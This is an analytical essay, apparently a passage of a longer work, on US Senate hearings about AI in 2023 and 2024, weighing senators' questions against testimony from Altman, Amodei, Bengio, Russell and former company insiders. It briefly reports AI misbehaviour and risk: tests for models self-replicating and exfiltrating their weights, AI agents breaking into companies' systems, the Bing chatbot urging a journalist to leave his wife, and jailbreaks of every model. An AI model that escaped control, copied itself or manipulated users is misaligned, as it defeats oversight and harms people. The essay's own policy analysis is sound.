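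John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume three things: that "many Members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence", that Congress might regulate it anyway and do damage, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use it to kill everyone. He then asked them for two or three specific rules in plain English. When Montgomery spoke of transparency and governance, he asked good questions that needed no technical knowledge: what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing and what the rules would be.

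In reply to Kennedy, Altman said regulators should test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model that could copy its own weights out of the company's computers and run them elsewhere would keep operating after the company switched off its servers. Altman wrote in his testimony that an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had already done a preliminary test of GPT-4's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 said the model had proved ineffective at replicating on its own.

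Kennedy asked Altman to send the information. He then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency and how much money he made. Nobody else mentioned self-replication for the rest of the hearing.

Kennedy's office followed up on the tests in writing. It asked for a list of OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations and a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 report in response to the first request, but he could not supply a list of required tests, five weeks after telling Kennedy that the law should require specific ones. He wrote that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had settled. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. The written questions, which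 may well have been the work of Kennedy's staff, drew out more about the proposal than most of the live exchanges did.

Ossoff went further than the other senators at the hearing in pressing for a definition of what an AI law would cover. He said any law would need one and asked Altman to try. Altman said the easier option was to set a threshold for the compute used in training, which regulators would have to lower as more efficient training techniques appeared. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be more accurate but harder to write. When Ossoff asked which capabilities, Altman offered to send a considered answer later, but Ossoff told him to give an opinion anyway. Altman named the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

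Ossoff later asked whether the law should forbid a capability itself or only its use, and Altman said both. Ossoff's questioning on licensing was the strongest because he kept pressing for a definition and raised this distinction, which is central to regulating general-purpose AI. Five months later, Biden's executive order used an easier measure, compute, for its reporting threshold.

Still, Ossoff and the other senators missed a problem with the first capability, persuasion. Altman had told Hawley that he was already worried about the power of existing models to persuade, and Marcus had cited evidence that they could. A licensing threshold based on persuasion might therefore have covered GPT-4, yet Altman had told Hirono that he did not want existing models to need licences.

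Support for a new agency was wide but not unanimous. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. Blumenthal said he could create ten new agencies and the companies would outmaneuver them all unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* notes that American courts treat computer code as speech, so a licence to develop it might conflict with the First Amendment. No senator raised this objection. Altman's own enthusiasm had faded by May 2025, when he warned another Senate committee against ill-considered regulation that would slow American AI (Fortune, 2025).

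### Values built into a model

In the most technical question of the day, Chris Coons of Delaware asked whether constitutional AI would be a more effective way to make a model safer than having people pick out harmful answers and training the model to avoid them. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic had published five months earlier, gives the model a written set of principles to guide its behaviour.

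Coons's description was correct. Altman talked at length about why OpenAI releases models gradually, and Coons interrupted to bring him back to the question. Altman then said that stating values in advance was extremely important and that training on human ratings was another way to do it. Coons may have been reading from a brief, but he noticed that Altman hadn't answered him. He didn't ask who would choose the values or how anyone could check that a model had learned them. Altman touched on the first question with Booker, saying the values had to come broadly from society.

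### Songs, newspapers and training data

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee spoke for Nashville's songwriters. She had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and received something like one of his own. She wanted Altman to commit to getting artists' consent before training on their work. He replied that Jukebox, the OpenAI music model she had mentioned, was a research release and not a product, and he never made the commitment. Her central point was fair, because OpenAI was training on large amounts of material from the public web without asking each author. The New York Times sued the company over the practice that December.

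Blackburn made one factual error when she praised OpenAI for deciding not to train its models on consumer data. She then asked for the same promise to musicians. OpenAI did not train on data that business customers sent through its API, but it could use ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, as Altman explained in his written testimony. He did not correct her directly, but he described the opt-out later when Blumenthal asked about privacy.

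Klobuchar asked how local newspapers would survive if AI companies used their reporting without paying. Altman said he hoped his tools would help news organisations, and that GPT-4 was a poor source of recent news because its training data ended in 2021. She told him newspapers needed to be paid for their content.

### What the senators asked about

The table gives a rough count, based on the transcript, of the senators who asked about each subject and those who only referred to it. Some senators appear in several rows.

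| Subject | Asked about it | Only referred to it |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and political disinformation | 4: Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono | Blumenthal, Welch |
| Liability | 3: Durbin, Graham, Hawley | Blumenthal, Klobuchar, Welch |
| Catastrophic risk | 3: Blumenthal, Kennedy, Hirono | Hawley, Graham |
| Copyright and payment for content | 2: Blackburn, Klobuchar | Coons, Welch |
| Jobs | 1: Blumenthal | Hawley, Welch |

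The row for catastrophic risk includes loosely related remarks. Blumenthal took the danger to be unemployment and later asked about self-awareness, Kennedy presented the danger as a hypothesis, and Hirono spoke of "major harms" from AGI after Altman had brought it up. Hawley and Graham only compared AI with the atom bomb. Alex Padilla of California does not appear in any row because he asked about languages other than English, and correctly said that fairness research had lagged for them.

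These numbers show that the senators concentrated on present harms. Altman remarked near the end that they had spent most of the day on current risks, and Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". This contradicts one of the best-known criticisms of the session, which the Washington Post journalist Will Oremus made in On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*. He said that the senators had focused on speculative harms from a superintelligent AI instead of present ones.

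Hawley raised the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, but he described it as a halt to all AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying that it concerned only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hawley used the correct version in his next question and went on to ask whether a pause would give companies time to write safety standards. No one corrected Hawley when he said IBM might lay off 7,800 people because of AI. The company's chief executive had actually said that AI could replace about that many back-office jobs over five years, partly through unfilled vacancies.

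### Well informed or deferential?

An article in the Deccan Herald credited the senators with a "budding understanding of the technology", and Booker called the hearing one of the best he had attended in that Congress. But Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Newsio that the praise for Altman sometimes sounded like "celebrity worship".

Plenty of evidence supports the charge. Booker called Altman "Sam" throughout, and both he and Blumenthal mentioned private conversations with him. The evening before, Altman had demonstrated ChatGPT at a dinner for about 60 House members. Fung (2023), in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*, quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who called the demonstration a "magic show" for the people who would regulate him. Kennedy's question about running the agency, even if he was joking, was a strange one to ask the head of a company the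 agency would oversee.

But senators didn't defer to industry as such. Graham and Kennedy repeatedly interrupted Montgomery, who represented a much older and larger company and doubted that a new agency was necessary. Altman had an easier time largely because he supported what many senators already wanted. When he avoided a question about lawsuits or definitions, Graham and Ossoff pressed him as hard as anyone else.

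The senators' deference shows more clearly in a question they did not ask. Marcus, sitting next to Altman, complained that outsiders did not know what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, and added that he guessed "Sam knows". Hawley, whose turn it was, moved on to another subject, and none of the senators who followed asked Altman what the data was. Thom Tillis, who was not there, later asked in writing what records OpenAI kept, and learned that most of the public material came from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

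Senators were well prepared on harms that resembled those of the internet, including fake news, lost royalties and manipulated voters, but much less prepared for software that acts on its own. In his opening statement, Marcus told them about Auto-GPT, an early AI agent that outside developers had built on OpenAI's technology and connected to the internet. He told Hirono that it frightened him, and later warned Blumenthal about tools that might order equipment or chemicals by themselves. Auto-GPT was easy to dismiss in 2023 because it was unreliable and often got stuck. No senator asked about it at the hearing or in the written questions to Altman.

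## The July and September 2023 Senate hearings

Ten weeks later, on 25 July 2023, the same Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Auto-GPT came up again, this time in a question from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who asked how it related to the idea of a "safety brake" that would stop a dangerous system. Amodei said such agents did not work very well yet, but they showed where the technology was going, which worried him.

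The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript lists only five senators as present for his testimony, and one of them, Jon Ossoff, did not speak. Seven attended on 12 September, when the witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. By then Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a plan for legislation.

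### Amodei's forecast on biological weapons

Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps keep people safe. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to see whether AI could supply those steps. The models of 2023 could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace, he said, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. At the end of the hearing he specified 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

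Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, explained why he expected such fast progress. He measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying three things: the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training methods. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year:

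slowest case: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 6 times a year

fastest case: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

Over two to three years, that is a 30-fold to 8,000-fold increase. The calculation supports the claim that models would improve quickly, but it doesn't show how much a model would need to improve before it could guide someone through making a weapon. Amodei relied on Anthropic's study for that, which he described only in outline and offered to explain to senators in private.

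His written forecast also included the condition that the risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left this out when he gave the forecast aloud, but returned to the need for restraints in his closing remarks.

Later events partly support this forecast about what models would be able to do. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone making such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, and both companies said they were acting before they had proof.

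Blumenthal had read the testimony closely. In his opening statement, before Amodei spoke, he correctly listed the three causes it gave for rapid progress. He also said that biological dangers could be two years away or less, although the testimony had said two to three years and attached a condition. Later he contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's use of graduate students, and asked whether the law should require testers to be suitably qualified. This was a good question because a test that finds nothing may only show that the tester did not know where to look. Amodei agreed, and added that regulators would have to keep changing the tests as they learned more, just as they had with aircraft.

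According to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), senators of both parties were alarmed that AI could be used in a biological attack. In the transcript, however, Blumenthal is the only senator who mentions this danger. Hawley's questions about national security concerned chips and what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Amodei connected the two subjects himself, saying that the most frightening uses of AI might be two to three years away, while moving chip production to the United States would take more like five to seven.

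### Russell and Bengio on control

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described his research as an attempt to work out how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He told the senators that the danger comes from machines that pursue a badly chosen objective, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. For example, social media companies trained their algorithms to get clicks, and the algorithms learned to manipulate users. He said language models made the problem harder because nobody knew what their objectives were, and they had probably absorbed human goals by learning to imitate people.

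Russell wanted the law to require a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted regulators to force companies to withdraw any system that broke the rules until the company could show that the system would never do so again. A company that might go out of business over a recall would have a strong reason to find out how its system worked.

Bengio said he and other leading researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, and now thought it could come within "a few years or decades". He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but did not explain the calculation. Because some risk would remain, he proposed that non-profit laboratories in several allied countries develop defences. He wanted several countries involved in case one stopped being a democracy.

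The senators asked about other subjects at first. Blumenthal began with threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, Amy Klobuchar about deepfakes and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and songwriters. Blumenthal promised to return to "black box algorithms" but never did, so he missed a chance to ask Russell why nobody knew what a language model's objectives were.

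Blumenthal turned to superhuman AI in the second round. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said, adding that it was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio replied that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei thought the risks from truly autonomous models would come later than those from biological misuse, though perhaps not much later. Blumenthal misread the witnesses by treating the short end of Bengio's range as a forecast they all shared. He also blurred Amodei's distinction between a person using AI to make a virus and an AI system deciding to make one by itself.

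He was more accurate about where the danger might come from. He asked for defences against three separate problems: malicious people, mistakes by AI and "malign operation of AI itself". He knew that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested their models for self-replication, and asked whether the law should require a way to shut down a dangerous system. He also noticed that companies had no duty to report alarming failures they discovered, and all three witnesses supported such a duty. In May he had taken Altman's warning about human extinction to be about jobs, but by July he understood the basic idea of loss of control.

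Blumenthal also understood why open-weight models make control harder. He cited users who had altered Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Amodei explained that a company can monitor or change a model on its own servers and cut off users, but can do none of this once the model's weights are public.

### The pause that Blumenthal ruled out

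Blumenthal briefly dismissed the idea of a pause in AI development while agreeing with Hawley about the need for American jobs. Some experts had called for one, he said, but "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any police.

He was right that there would be no pause. But Bengio and Russell had both signed the open letter calling for one, and he did not ask either of them how a pause could work or who would enforce it. Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, had also told Congress in writing that strict safety tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". The subcommittee ignored this, and the official volume lists no written questions to the witnesses.

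### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published the two senators' plan on 7 September 2023. Its five parts covered licensing, liability, export controls, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

The licensing part would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment, handle its data properly and report serious incidents. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff addressed Hawley's complaint in May that industries capture their regulators.

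The senators did not say how powerful a model had to be before its developer needed a licence. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need one, although Altman had wanted to exempt existing models. The Center for AI Policy argued in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that a bill would need specific criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the key elements of a licensing scheme needed definitions.

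The plan also depended on tests that could find dangers before a model's release. Amodei had warned in July that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily find everything a model might do wrong until many people were using it. Incident reports would have helped regulators learn about failures the tests missed, but only after those failures had happened.

Ossoff examined the licensing idea more closely than anyone else at the September hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, he asked whether the law should cover whichever models were the most powerful at the time or every model above a fixed level. Smith called this one of the critical questions. He described a small open-source model that did only a few things well but could help someone create a dangerous virus. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would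 miss it.

Ossoff then asked whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith said it would mostly need one to deploy the model. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put GPT in its Office software, or whether GPT would need one before Microsoft could have it. Smith chose the second, comparing GPT to an aircraft that regulators certify before Boeing can sell it to an airline. This settled a point that senators had left vague in May, but a licence to deploy does not cover a model that causes harm during testing, as AI agents had done by 2026. Smith did suggest that companies might also have to tell a regulator when they started and finished training a model.

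Ossoff asked how regulation could work without international law, since trained models are easy to move and someone could run one on a computer with no internet connection. Dally agreed that even very large models would fit on a USB drive. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes. Hartzog warned that tracking every copy would require unprecedented surveillance. Ossoff had grasped a basic weakness of licensing, which works best when a few developers keep their models on their own servers.

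The liability part would have let regulators and injured people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms that courts recognise. Congress would also have made clear that Section 230 did not protect AI companies. An injured person would have to show which model caused the harm and which company was responsible. That is fairly easy when a company runs its own chatbot, but much harder when someone else has altered an open-weight model. The framework did not address who should be liable in such cases. Russell had said in July that the answer was not clear, but he thought the original developer should bear some of the responsibility, like a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets.

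The framework did not mention loss of control either. In July, and again when Smith used the term in September, "safety brakes" meant a way to stop a dangerous system. The framework's examples of safety brakes were telling people when AI was making decisions about them and letting them request human review. These protections are useful to someone whose loan application a bank has rejected, but they would not stop a system that was copying itself.

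Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress did not pass the framework. Two years later he and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would forbid companies to release an advanced model until the model met its safety criteria. MacKenzie noted in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would have to submit their systems to tests for weaponisation and loss-of-control risks. The bill therefore covered the danger missing from the senators' 2023 plan.

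Another draft bill took up one of Amodei's 2023 suggestions, that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, oversee AI testing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft, which would give CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, a basis in law and could override several state laws that regulate frontier developers.

### Science fiction and half measures

Dally told the September hearing that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". He argued that a model is a computer program that takes an input and produces an output, and that people will always decide how much power to give it. Blumenthal misquoted him as saying that autonomous AI was science fiction, then asked how to stop the science fiction from coming true. Dally corrected him, pointing out that self-driving vehicles already existed. He said that for critical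 uses, companies should keep a person between the model's output and anything that could cause harm.

This was advice about how to use AI, and companies were free to ignore it. Developers had already connected Auto-GPT's output to the internet, as Blumenthal knew from the July hearing. But he thanked Dally and ended his turn without asking what would happen when companies removed the human to save money, or whether a capable system might persuade the human to approve something harmful. No other senator challenged the claim, and neither Bengio nor Russell was there to answer it.

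Hartzog objected to the usual remedies for a different reason. He said audits, transparency and ethical principles were "half measures", which he later defined as necessary but not sufficient, because they left companies' financial incentives alone. He asked lawmakers to resist the idea that AI is inevitable and to consider whether some systems should exist at all. He favored banning emotion recognition, predictive policing and facial surveillance in public places. Mazie Hirono reasonably asked what a full measure would look like for a technology that anybody can use for anything.

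Hawley spent much of his time on children. He pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13, noting that it had urged a journalist to leave his wife. Smith said Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day and would keep learning from how people used the product. Hawley replied that he didn't want 13-year-olds to be Microsoft's "guinea pig". He understood that a company that repairs a chatbot after it misbehaves is using its customers to find the faults. He returned to the subject two years later, when parents testified about chatbots.

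Senator John Kennedy said most of his colleagues knew only that AI could make life better "if it doesn't make our lives worse first", and that they were not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill. He preferred small steps, such as a law requiring companies to tell people when a "robot" had produced what they were seeing and who owned it.

### Leach's study of the six hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the subcommittee's six AI hearings from 2023 and 2024, a total of 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are serving the nation in a contest with its rivals. She also found that senators often dropped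 the witnesses' qualifications. In May, for example, Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or tackle climate change, but in July Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The study is small and interpretive. Leach does not report that a second person checked her coding, and she gives examples of each belief without counting how often it appeared. Her witness numbers are inconsistent, with 21 in her methods but a later statement that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives. Her appendix names 21 people and classes eight of them purely as technology industry. Even ten of 21 would be just under half, which does not support her statement that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the industry. She also attributes one of Dally's September remarks to the May hearing.

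Two of her quotations look different in context. She quotes Blumenthal's sentence about cancer and climate change but stops before he calls these "potentially productive uses". She also cites Klobuchar's call for an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of nationalism and links it to a hands-off approach to regulation, but Klobuchar was asking Congress to put guardrails in place instead of leaving the job to other countries.

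A bigger problem is Leach's premise that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy". Bengio had rejected this idea in July, when Hawley asked whether companies should pay people for using their data. He said an answer often couldn't be traced to one source, because the systems "are not just copying" but combining information from many places.

Later results in mathematics and science contradict the premise that models can only repeat their training data. In December 2023, Google DeepMind reported that FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions, had improved on the best known answers to the cap set problem, a puzzle about arranging points so that no three are in a line. In 2025, researchers used language models trained on DNA to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. By late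 2026, AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, with proofs it could not have copied because nobody had written them. Models do sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word, which matters in copyright cases.

Without the premise, Leach has much less reason to conclude that AI will never live up to its promises. Her question about who will benefit is still a good one, and Hawley asked it at both hearings. She is also right that witnesses and senators talked about AI as inevitable, as Blumenthal did when he ruled out a pause. But she goes too far when she says he believed Congress would not meaningfully shape AI, since he said in September, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation."

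National rivalry was also a common theme, but people drew different conclusions from it. Dally argued that America could lose its lead if it strictly limited chip sales, while Hawley cited the threat from China when he pressed Microsoft to close its research centres there. Leach's complaint that the hearings neglected present harms is only partly right. No senator asked about AI's use of energy and water in July or September, but much of the questioning was about elections, children and jobs.

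Her finding about dropped qualifications holds up best, although the clearest examples from these two hearings concern dangers rather than benefits. Blumenthal left out the condition in Amodei's biological forecast and the longer half of Bengio's range. Amodei had left out the same condition when he gave the forecast aloud, so Blumenthal was not solely responsible for that omission.

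## The September 2024 Senate hearing with former AI company insiders

On 17 September 2024, a year after hearing from Microsoft and Nvidia, the same subcommittee questioned four people who had worked at AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley said these witnesses could test the rosy predictions executives had made in earlier testimony.

William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching how to understand and control AI systems, and had resigned that February. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. David Evan Harris had worked on elections and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Margaret Mitchell had founded Google's ethical AI team and now worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

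### Who attended and what they asked

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) is the fullest public record of the session, the last of the six hearings that Leach analysed. The transcript is unofficial and contains errors, such as "San" for Altman's first name. Seven senators speak in it: Hawley, Richard Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, John Kennedy, Amy Klobuchar, Alex Padilla and Marsha Blackburn.

The video of the hearing lasts two hours and 13 minutes, according to *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Haggstrom, 2024). The transcript does not show how long each senator stayed. Blumenthal left to vote while Hawley presided, and Blackburn was moving between several hearings that day. After Blackburn's turn, Blumenthal asked all the remaining questions, and that part fills about a third of the transcript. He was also the only senator to ask Saunders a question.

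| Subject | Senators who asked about it |
|---|---|
| Safety practices and incentives inside companies | Blumenthal, Hawley |
| Elections and deepfakes | Blumenthal, Klobuchar |
| Regulation, innovation and China | Blumenthal, Hawley |
| Government expertise and testing | Durbin, Padilla |
| Privacy and payment for creators' work | Blackburn, Klobuchar |
| Licensing, labels and liability | Kennedy |
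| AI agents | Blackburn |
| Whistleblowers, child safety and open-weight models | Blumenthal |
| When AGI might arrive | Blumenthal |
| Theft of models, biological weapons | Nobody |

Altman was already famous, and his hearing, the first of the series, drew thirteen senators, who each had seven minutes for questions instead of five. Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew only five senators, and Microsoft's president drew seven. Attendance therefore doesn't show that senators generally preferred chief executives to insiders.

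A memorandum by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) listed intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and economic security as the senators' main concerns at Altman's hearing. Three of those four came up again at the insiders' hearing, but nobody asked about jobs.

### How soon AGI might arrive

Toner told the senators that the biggest gap between insiders and the public concerned AGI. Many people at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic thought they might build it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take only one to three. She was describing what insiders believed and did not cite a survey. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, but insiders also see new systems before the public does. Toner (2024) added in her written testimony that experts had no neutral way to settle their disagreements about the pace of progress.

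Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Near the end of the hearing, he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, but said it would probably take longer. These are separate claims, since an AI system could be very dangerous without being able to do most jobs.

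Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. Mitchell (2024) called "general purpose" a myth, arguing that developers train models on many tasks at once without specifying which. She recommended building models for particular tasks because they would be easier to test and control. That is still a sound argument for narrow models, but her doubts about generality look weaker now. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*, the best model in OpenAI's entry for an international programming contest had already reached gold-medal level in mathematics, and OpenAI used it without modification.

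Blumenthal used the shortest forecast in his opening statement, saying that "one to three years has been the latest prediction". Toner had attributed that range only to some insiders. Blumenthal had simplified Yoshua Bengio's estimate in a similar way in 2023. This time, the simplification did not change the conclusion, because Toner also wanted Congress to prepare immediately.

Just before closing the hearing, Blumenthal returned to the question of when human-level AI would arrive. He called it the "64 billion question" and said the witnesses didn't have to answer it. Harris suggested that the date might not matter much to senators, since people worried about extinction and people worried about deepfakes wanted the same laws on licensing, liability and labelling. Blumenthal agreed and said Congress should act at once whatever the date.

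This was reasonable for those laws, but the date matters for other decisions. When Hawley asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right. Hawley moved on to China without asking what those predictions were.

Saunders's three years run until September 2027. By December 2026, no company had built a system that clearly met OpenAI's definition of AGI. But AI had solved long-standing mathematical problems, and AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the kind of autonomous cyberattack that Saunders had named as one of two catastrophic risks from AGI.

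### What OpenAI's o1 had shown

Saunders's main evidence was o1, which OpenAI had released in preview five days earlier. OpenAI (2024) used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the o1 models to reason. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

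As a teenager, Saunders had trained for years for an international computer science competition. He told the senators that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own.

The gold medal needs a large qualification. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It had the same ten hours as the students to solve six problems and could make up to 50 submissions for each. The system generated many possible programs, selected 50 per problem and scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal.

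OpenAI's model reached a gold-medal score of 362.14 only when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the limit. A member of OpenAI's reasoning team, posting as yummy on the programming site Codeforces, said the model was still some way from the best human performance.

No senator asked whether o1 had won under the contest's rules. Less than a year after Saunders testified, however, OpenAI's 2025 entry earned a gold-level score within the students' time and submission limits.

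Saunders's statement about biology was closer to OpenAI's own findings. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* quotes OpenAI as saying that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders told the senators this, but left out that OpenAI had rated the risk only "medium". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI chose that rating because such experts already knew a great deal and non-experts could not use the models to create a biological threat.

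The rating mattered because OpenAI's policy allowed it to release a medium-risk model but not a high-risk one. The essay *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* points out that OpenAI released o1-preview while it was still developing a laboratory test of whether the model could help novices. This supports Saunders's complaint that the company put deployment ahead of rigour. But he overstated his case when he called o1 the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, since Amodei had reported such steps in 2023 models.

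Blumenthal had taken up Amodei's warning, but nobody asked Saunders about his, even after he raised the danger again. The second time, Saunders said OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons, and that users could "jailbreak" every existing model, meaning trick it into giving advice its developer had tried to block.

### Weak security and rushed tests

Saunders (2024) also made the most specific allegation of the day, that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He later said that if a foreign government stole a model before anyone understood its dangers, both countries would have it and each might fear how the other would use it.

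No senator asked whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses or who had checked. Hawley, who often spoke about the threat from China, asked Toner about Chinese competition but did not ask Saunders about theft. Unless senators followed up in writing, the subcommittee ignored the warnings about theft and biological weapons, although a witness had raised each more than once.

Hawley used Toner's testimony well to show that what Altman had told the subcommittee could be accurate but less reassuring than it sounded. He read out Altman's 2023 statement that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing them, then asked her whether it was accurate. She said the company's work could be described that way, but the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. A safety team might help design a product from the start, or it might receive the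 product a couple of weeks before launch.

Toner gave Blumenthal two examples, both from public reports. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. People inside OpenAI had also raised concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o, which came out the day before a rival event at Google.

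Blumenthal then asked whether companies rewarded employees for safety or for speed. Saunders said OpenAI often promised customers a release date and decided afterwards how much safety work to do. Harris and Mitchell said that employees seeking promotion for safety work at Facebook and Google could not prove that they had prevented a disaster. The question required no technical knowledge, and the answers explained why a company's safety team might have little influence.

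Durbin, who introduced himself as a "liberal arts lawyer", asked whether the government could regulate an industry whose work it did not understand. Mitchell said that it could hire experts, but that they would be turning down million-dollar pay packages. Padilla asked how Congress could tell whether the government's new testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were working. Toner replied that much of the testing would happen in private, so Congress would have to work closely with the testers.

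Blackburn asked Toner the most forward-looking question, which was whether systems that can act pose different threats from systems that can only think. Toner said that companies could already turn a chatbot into a basic agent by adding some software, and that as far as she knew every leading company was working on agents. No senator had asked about agents in May 2023. Blackburn's question shows that she had grasped the distinction. She may have prepared the question in advance, however, and she turned to Tennessee's songwriters instead of following up.

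Toner also disputed the argument that regulation would let China take the lead. She thought Chinese companies were far from overtaking American ones. DeepSeek's R1, released four months after the hearing, showed that the gap was narrower than her testimony implied, though American models still led in late 2026.

### Elections, children and open-weight models

Klobuchar spent much of her turn on two bills against election deepfakes that she said Senator Mitch McConnell was holding up. Harris told her about two similar California bills he had worked on, which were awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Newsom signed both that day, but a federal judge struck them down in 2025.

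Kennedy said that the American people did not understand what the witnesses were talking about and that "many times, neither do I". He made Harris explain labelling one step at a time, then summarised every method as a form of notice. That summary was too simple, because an invisible watermark, unlike a visible label, informs only people with software to detect it. Kennedy had already raised this problem when he asked what good a hidden signal would do a consumer.

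Blumenthal asked about AI-generated sexual images of children. He cited a survey in which one in ten young people said friends or classmates had made such images of other children. In the transcript, he then seems to say that one in ten had made them personally. These claims are very different, because a whole class may know about the same culprit.

On open-weight models, Harris repeated Amodei's point that a company loses control of a model once its weights are public, and urged senators not to exempt such models from AI laws. He criticised Hugging Face for continuing to host copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data had included abuse images. Mitchell, who worked there, said she had not known. She favoured degrees of openness, such as requiring people to identify themselves or complete training before downloading a model. Such requirements can screen the first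 person to download a model but cannot stop that person from passing it on. Blumenthal did not ask about this limitation.

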